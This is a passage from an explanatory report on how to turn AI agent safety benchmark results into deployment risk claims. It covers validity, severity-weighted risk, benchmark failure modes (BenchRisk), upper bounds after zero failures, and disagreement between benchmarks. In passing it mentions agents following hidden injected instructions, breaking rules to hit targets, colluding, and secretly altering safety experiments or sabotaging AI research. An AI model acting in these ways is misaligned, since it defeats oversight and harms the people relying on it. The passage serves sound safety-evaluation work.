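If researchers rebuilt the conditions of the Hugging Face attack in a sealed network and a new model behaved well in every run, the result would be encouraging but would describe only those runs. To make a claim about risk in deployment, the researchers would also need evidence that the test measured the right behaviour, that its scenarios resembled real use and that there were enough runs. They would also need to estimate the harm a failure would cause.

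### From a score to a risk claim

An invented example shows how each step can go wrong. An airline wants a group of agents to rebook passengers after cancelled flights. In a benchmark, the agents gave two passengers the same seat in one of 50 runs, a failure rate of 2%.

| Step | What the airline needs | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The score counts double bookings | The score counts messages in which agents disagree about a seat, even if they sort it out |
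| Scenarios | The test resembles real cancellations | The test cancels one flight at a time, but a storm cancels fifty |
| Precision | There are enough runs | One failure in 50 runs fits any true rate from below 0.1% to nearly 11% |
| Severity | The airline knows what a failure costs | Most passengers can take the next flight, but one is travelling for surgery |

Reid and colleagues describe these problems as questions of validity. Construct validity is whether a score measures the intended behaviour, external validity is whether a result carries over to other settings, and criterion validity is whether scores predict real outcomes. The airline could check criterion validity by comparing scores with later complaints about seats. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, nobody has checked the results of agent safety benchmarks against data on real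 incidents.

Safety engineers commonly express risk as

risk = severity × likelihood.

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety benchmarks should do the same. They reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of cases that a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

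Likelihood depends on how often the risky situation arises as well as how often agents fail in it. Suppose two airlines use the same agents, with the same 2% failure rate, and each sells 100,000 tickets.

| | Airline A | Airline B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tickets that need rebooking | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rebookings | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected double bookings | 20 | 2 |
| Average cost of each | $50 | $5,000 |
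| Expected cost | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Airline B has a tenth of the failures but ten times the expected cost, and the benchmark score is the same for both.

This multiplication only works if severity has meaningful units. On a scale from 1 to 5, a level-5 harm could be a thousand times worse than a level-4 harm, so an average of the two would mean very little. Yu and colleagues point out that scores in general have a similar problem, since halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to its users. They also recommend calling a benchmark's failure rate an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, because it describes only the chosen test cases.

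### Known and unknown risks

Yu and colleagues also sorted the 210 benchmarks by whether researchers are aware of the risk and whether they understand it, meaning they have evidence about how it occurs.

| | Understood | Not yet understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Aware of the risk** | Known knowns: 170 benchmarks | Known unknowns: 33 |
| **Not aware of the risk** | Unknown knowns: 5 | Unknown unknowns: 2 |

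*Known knowns* are risks such as bias or jailbreaks, which benchmarks test with prepared prompts. *Known unknowns* are risks that researchers expect but can't yet describe well, so they search for new examples, such as by automatically varying an attack. *Unknown knowns* are problems that specialists have documented but safety testers rarely consider, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. *Unknown unknowns* are failures that nobody has foreseen. Yu and colleagues credit only a few benchmarks with finding any, including LLMArena, which puts several agents together. They cite it as evidence that interaction can reveal herding, where agents follow each other.

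By these definitions, the Hugging Face attack was a known unknown, because researchers had named the risk but not measured it.

The imbalance in the table is a reason to be cautious about good scores, because a model can do well on 170 tests of familiar risks and still fail in an unfamiliar way. The imbalance doesn't show how many tests each category should have, since open-ended experiments and incident reports may be better than benchmarks at finding unforeseen failures.

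### How a benchmark can mislead its users

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, read the documentation of 26 language model benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could give people bad information for a decision, along with 196 possible remedies. The table shows eight of the 57, with invented examples from multi-agent testing.

| Problem | Multi-agent example |
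|---|---|
| The topic is too broad for the test to cover | A test of "collusion" contains only price-setting |
| Language models write the test cases | A model does better on scenarios that it wrote |
| The test cases share a feature that a model can exploit | The traitor is always the agent that speaks first |
| Developers build the scorer or the answers into their system | The agents check every message with the benchmark's own judge before sending it |
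| The scorer performs poorly | An automated judge mistakes ordinary haggling for a cartel |
| The score has no margin of error | A leaderboard ranks groups of agents on five runs each |
| Users misunderstand the charts | A reader takes a long bar to mean a safe system when it means a high failure rate |
| Developers can run the test as often as they like | They adjust the agents until the score improves |

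McGregor and colleagues turned the list into a scoring system called BenchRisk. Each problem has a severity *s* between 0 and 1, and BenchRisk assumes that it will occur unless the benchmark's creators have done something about it. If their remedies reduce the likelihood from 1 to *l* and leave the severity unchanged, the benchmark earns

s − (s × l)

points. For example, unlimited testing has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts how often developers can run it, which BenchRisk assumes reduces the likelihood to 0.3. It therefore earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns nothing.

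BenchRisk adds up a benchmark's points in each of five areas and converts each total to a score out of 100. All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses in at least one area. Most scored very poorly on longevity, which is how long a benchmark stays informative. The private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52 for longevity and the public version scored 9. However, other researchers can't easily repeat or examine a private test.

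The BenchRisk scores also depend heavily on judgement, because experts estimated the severities and the effects of the remedies. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies, with a kappa of 0.53. Some of the BenchRisk researchers helped create AILuminate, which had the best average score. McGregor and colleagues plan to let benchmark creators report their own remedies without providing evidence. BenchRisk's list of problems is therefore more useful than its ranking of benchmarks.

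None of the nine multi-agent benchmarks in Li and colleagues' audit is among the 26. McGregor and colleagues' list also leaves out problems specific to simulators, such as whether a simulated environment behaves like the real one. Since most multi-agent tests use some kind of simulation, a multi-agent benchmark could still mislead even if all 57 problems were fixed.

### What no failures in 300 runs means

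Serious failures may be rare, so a clean result has to come from many runs before it says much. If each run independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 runs, this is about 1%, so a system that passes all 300 could still fail up to about 1,000 times in 100,000 comparable deployments.

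| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 100,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true number may well be zero, since the bound is only the highest value the test can't rule out. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how severe the failure is. An airline might accept it for double bookings, but a hospital couldn't accept it for wrongly deleted patient records.

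Reid and colleagues therefore advise against relying on many ordinary runs to find rare failures. They recommend making failures more likely, for example by breaking a tool, corrupting messages or adding a faulty agent. Suppose that a group fails in 20% of runs when its calendar tool breaks, and that the tool breaks in one task out of 1,000. This problem would then cause failures in

0.2 × 0.001 = 0.02%

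of tasks, or 20 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would produce one such failure every 5,000 runs on average, whereas the stress test would find several in 50. But the stress test only covers problems that somebody has thought of, and the estimate also needs real data on how often tools break.

The formula also assumes independent observations, which groups of agents often don't provide. Suppose researchers run a group of ten agents 30 times and none of the 300 agents misbehaves. Because agents in the same run read the same messages and affect each other, the upper bound should be higher than the 1% that n = 300 gives. If they always behaved alike, there would be only 30 independent observations, and the bound would be 9.5%. With a correlation of 0.2 between agents in the same run, the formula used earlier for DeepMind's swarm gives the equivalent of about 107 independent observations and a bound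 of about 2.8%.

When no agent misbehaves, researchers can't estimate this correlation from the results, because there are no failures to compare. The cautious choice is to treat each run, rather than each agent, as one observation. Runs may not be independent either, as AISI and OpenAI found when agents used accounts or messages from other runs. Researchers can avoid this by resetting the whole environment between runs, including any outside services that agents can write to.

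More runs won't correct for differences between the simulation and real use. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger if the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of five, an observed rate of 2% becomes a planning estimate of 10%. This doesn't work if the observed rate is zero, because the estimate is then zero too, so it is sensible to multiply the upper bound instead. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 1%, which gives a planning estimate of 5%.

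Yu and colleagues likewise suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. This is reasonable for easy or incomplete tests, but not for tests harsher than ordinary use, such as *Agents of Chaos*. Results from harsher tests can overstate the risk, and applying a safety factor could overstate it further.

### Do benchmarks agree about which models are safe?

If several benchmarks measured general safety, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Li and colleagues checked this with twelve models and four benchmarks: AgentHarm; AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test how agents handle hidden instructions; and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target.

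They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, a researcher adds up each model's ranks on all the benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, some models will have very low totals and others very high ones. If the benchmarks disagree, the totals will be similar. Without ties,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)],

where *m* is the number of benchmarks, *n* is the number of models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total.

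For example, if two benchmarks both rank three models in the order A, B, C, their rank totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and W is 1. If the second benchmark reverses the order, every total is 4, so S and W are both 0.

Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, meaning unrelated rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25, so these benchmarks agreed slightly less than chance would predict. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench but the worst possible score on AgentDojo.

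The benchmarks may disagree because they measure different things. A model can refuse harmful requests from a user and still follow malicious instructions on a web page. In that case, a developer can't use any one of the benchmarks as a general measure of safety, though the disagreement isn't a fault in them.

The check was also so small that it could easily have missed moderate agreement. One model didn't complete AgentHarm, so the calculation covered only 11, and with 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. Several rankings also depend on tiny differences. On AgentHarm, failing two tasks out of 50 instead of three was enough to improve a model's rank. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models never failed and the other failed once, so the benchmark provided almost no information about their order.

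A scoring mistake could matter even more, because the AgentDojo scores may be reversed, making the safest models appear the least safe. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in the paper's table, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19 for the published scores and about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01) with AgentDojo reversed. The agreement between benchmarks would then be statistically significant, partly because Grok 4.20 would rank last on all four.

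Li and colleagues take the similar ranking of models in four of AgentDojo's five test areas as evidence that the high scores are genuine. But if the scores were reversed in every area, the rankings would still agree. Checking a few of the original transcripts would show whether the scores are reversed. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that safety benchmarks contradict each other.

The check covered misuse, hidden instructions and goal misalignment, but no multi-agent risks. It therefore can't show whether two tests of collusion would rank models in the same order. A multi-agent version would also have to rank whole systems, because the same model can behave differently when the agents have different roles or ways of communicating.

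### New tests, better measurements or closer monitoring?

Researchers disagree about what to do next, partly because they have different uses for the results. Some want to build tests for the threat models that have none, such as groups of agents that sabotage AI research. Better statistics can't reveal a failure that can't occur in any existing test. Even an imprecise new test can be useful, because a single failure shows that such a failure is possible. Li and colleagues recommend, for example, testing whether agents become less safe over ten or more sessions, and whether an early mistake grows over five or more tool calls.

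The main objection to a new test is that it can repeat the weaknesses of the old ones. A test with five scenarios, no single-agent baseline and no measure of severity fills an empty cell in a coverage matrix but provides little evidence about risk. This objection is much stronger when agents pass than when they fail, because a clean result on a small test is almost no evidence of safety. A trace of agents secretly changing a safety experiment, however, would deserve attention even if it came from one run.

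Others would improve measurements first. Li and colleagues propose that the field agree on eight to ten benchmarks for everyone to use, instead of continually adding more. They would also require every new benchmark to report:

- the threat model and how much authority the agents have
- how realistic the environment is
- safety together with usefulness, and how often agents refuse harmless tasks
- the severity of the harm
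- the variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the researchers checked any automated judge
- how closely the safety scores follow the models' general ability

A multi-agent benchmark should also report the number of agents, the number of independent runs and the result of a matched comparison. Readers could then tell whether a new version of a system is safer or only scored better by chance.

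However, better reporting on existing tests would mostly give more precise answers about familiar risks. A small set of shared benchmarks would also be an obvious target for developers, who could improve their scores without making their systems safer. Private test cases would reduce that problem but make the results harder for outsiders to check. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that companies could adopt severity scales and safety margins too early and use them mainly to appear compliant.

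The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gives less weight to benchmarks. In its 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing a whole system in four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a small pilot with extra human supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. At each stage, they recommend that the organisation deploying the system compare the results with what it expected and investigate any differences before continuing.

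They illustrate the approach with a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads one number in a sales report. Other agents then order materials, plan production and book transport based on the mistake. The manufacturer could first test the forecasting agent on different number formats, such as "105K" and "105.000,00". Next, it could insert the error into an isolated copy of the whole system and add up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. Finally, it could measure how long a human manager takes to trace the problem to its source. A general benchmark might include the misreading, but it couldn't estimate the cost to this manufacturer.

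The institute's second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), was written for the Australian government and adds a way to decide what protection a system needs. It distinguishes controls that prevent a failure from those that detect it and limit the damage, and it recommends checking that the controls work and evaluating the system throughout its life. The severity of a failure depends on how the system is used, so the same failure might need few controls in one organisation and many in another.

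A company can apply these controls to every agent it owns, because it can monitor and change them. If its agents work with a supplier's agents, it needs an agreement with the supplier, and on the open internet there may be nobody to make an agreement with. System-level analysis therefore works best when one organisation runs all the agents and can see the whole system.

Staged deployment has statistical limits too. A pilot with 300 tasks and no failures leaves the same 1% upper bound on the failure rate as a benchmark of the same size, even though the tasks are real. The extra supervision in a pilot may also hide coordination problems that appear when people supervise less, as the 2025 report acknowledges. Monitoring produces more data, but only about failures that leave some sign. There are also few deployments to learn from so far. In interviews with a selection of companies in 2026, the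 institute found that few deliberately connect their agents to each other.

The choice between relying on tests before deployment and learning from failures after it depends largely on whether people can undo the harm. An airline can start by letting its agents handle a few rebookings, compensate anyone who loses a seat, and use the complaints to check whether its benchmark predicts real failures. A developer whose agents might attack outside systems or corrupt the safety tests of the next model can't safely learn this way. For those risks, most of the evidence has to come from sealed tests before deployment, even though their results are harder to translate into a probability.
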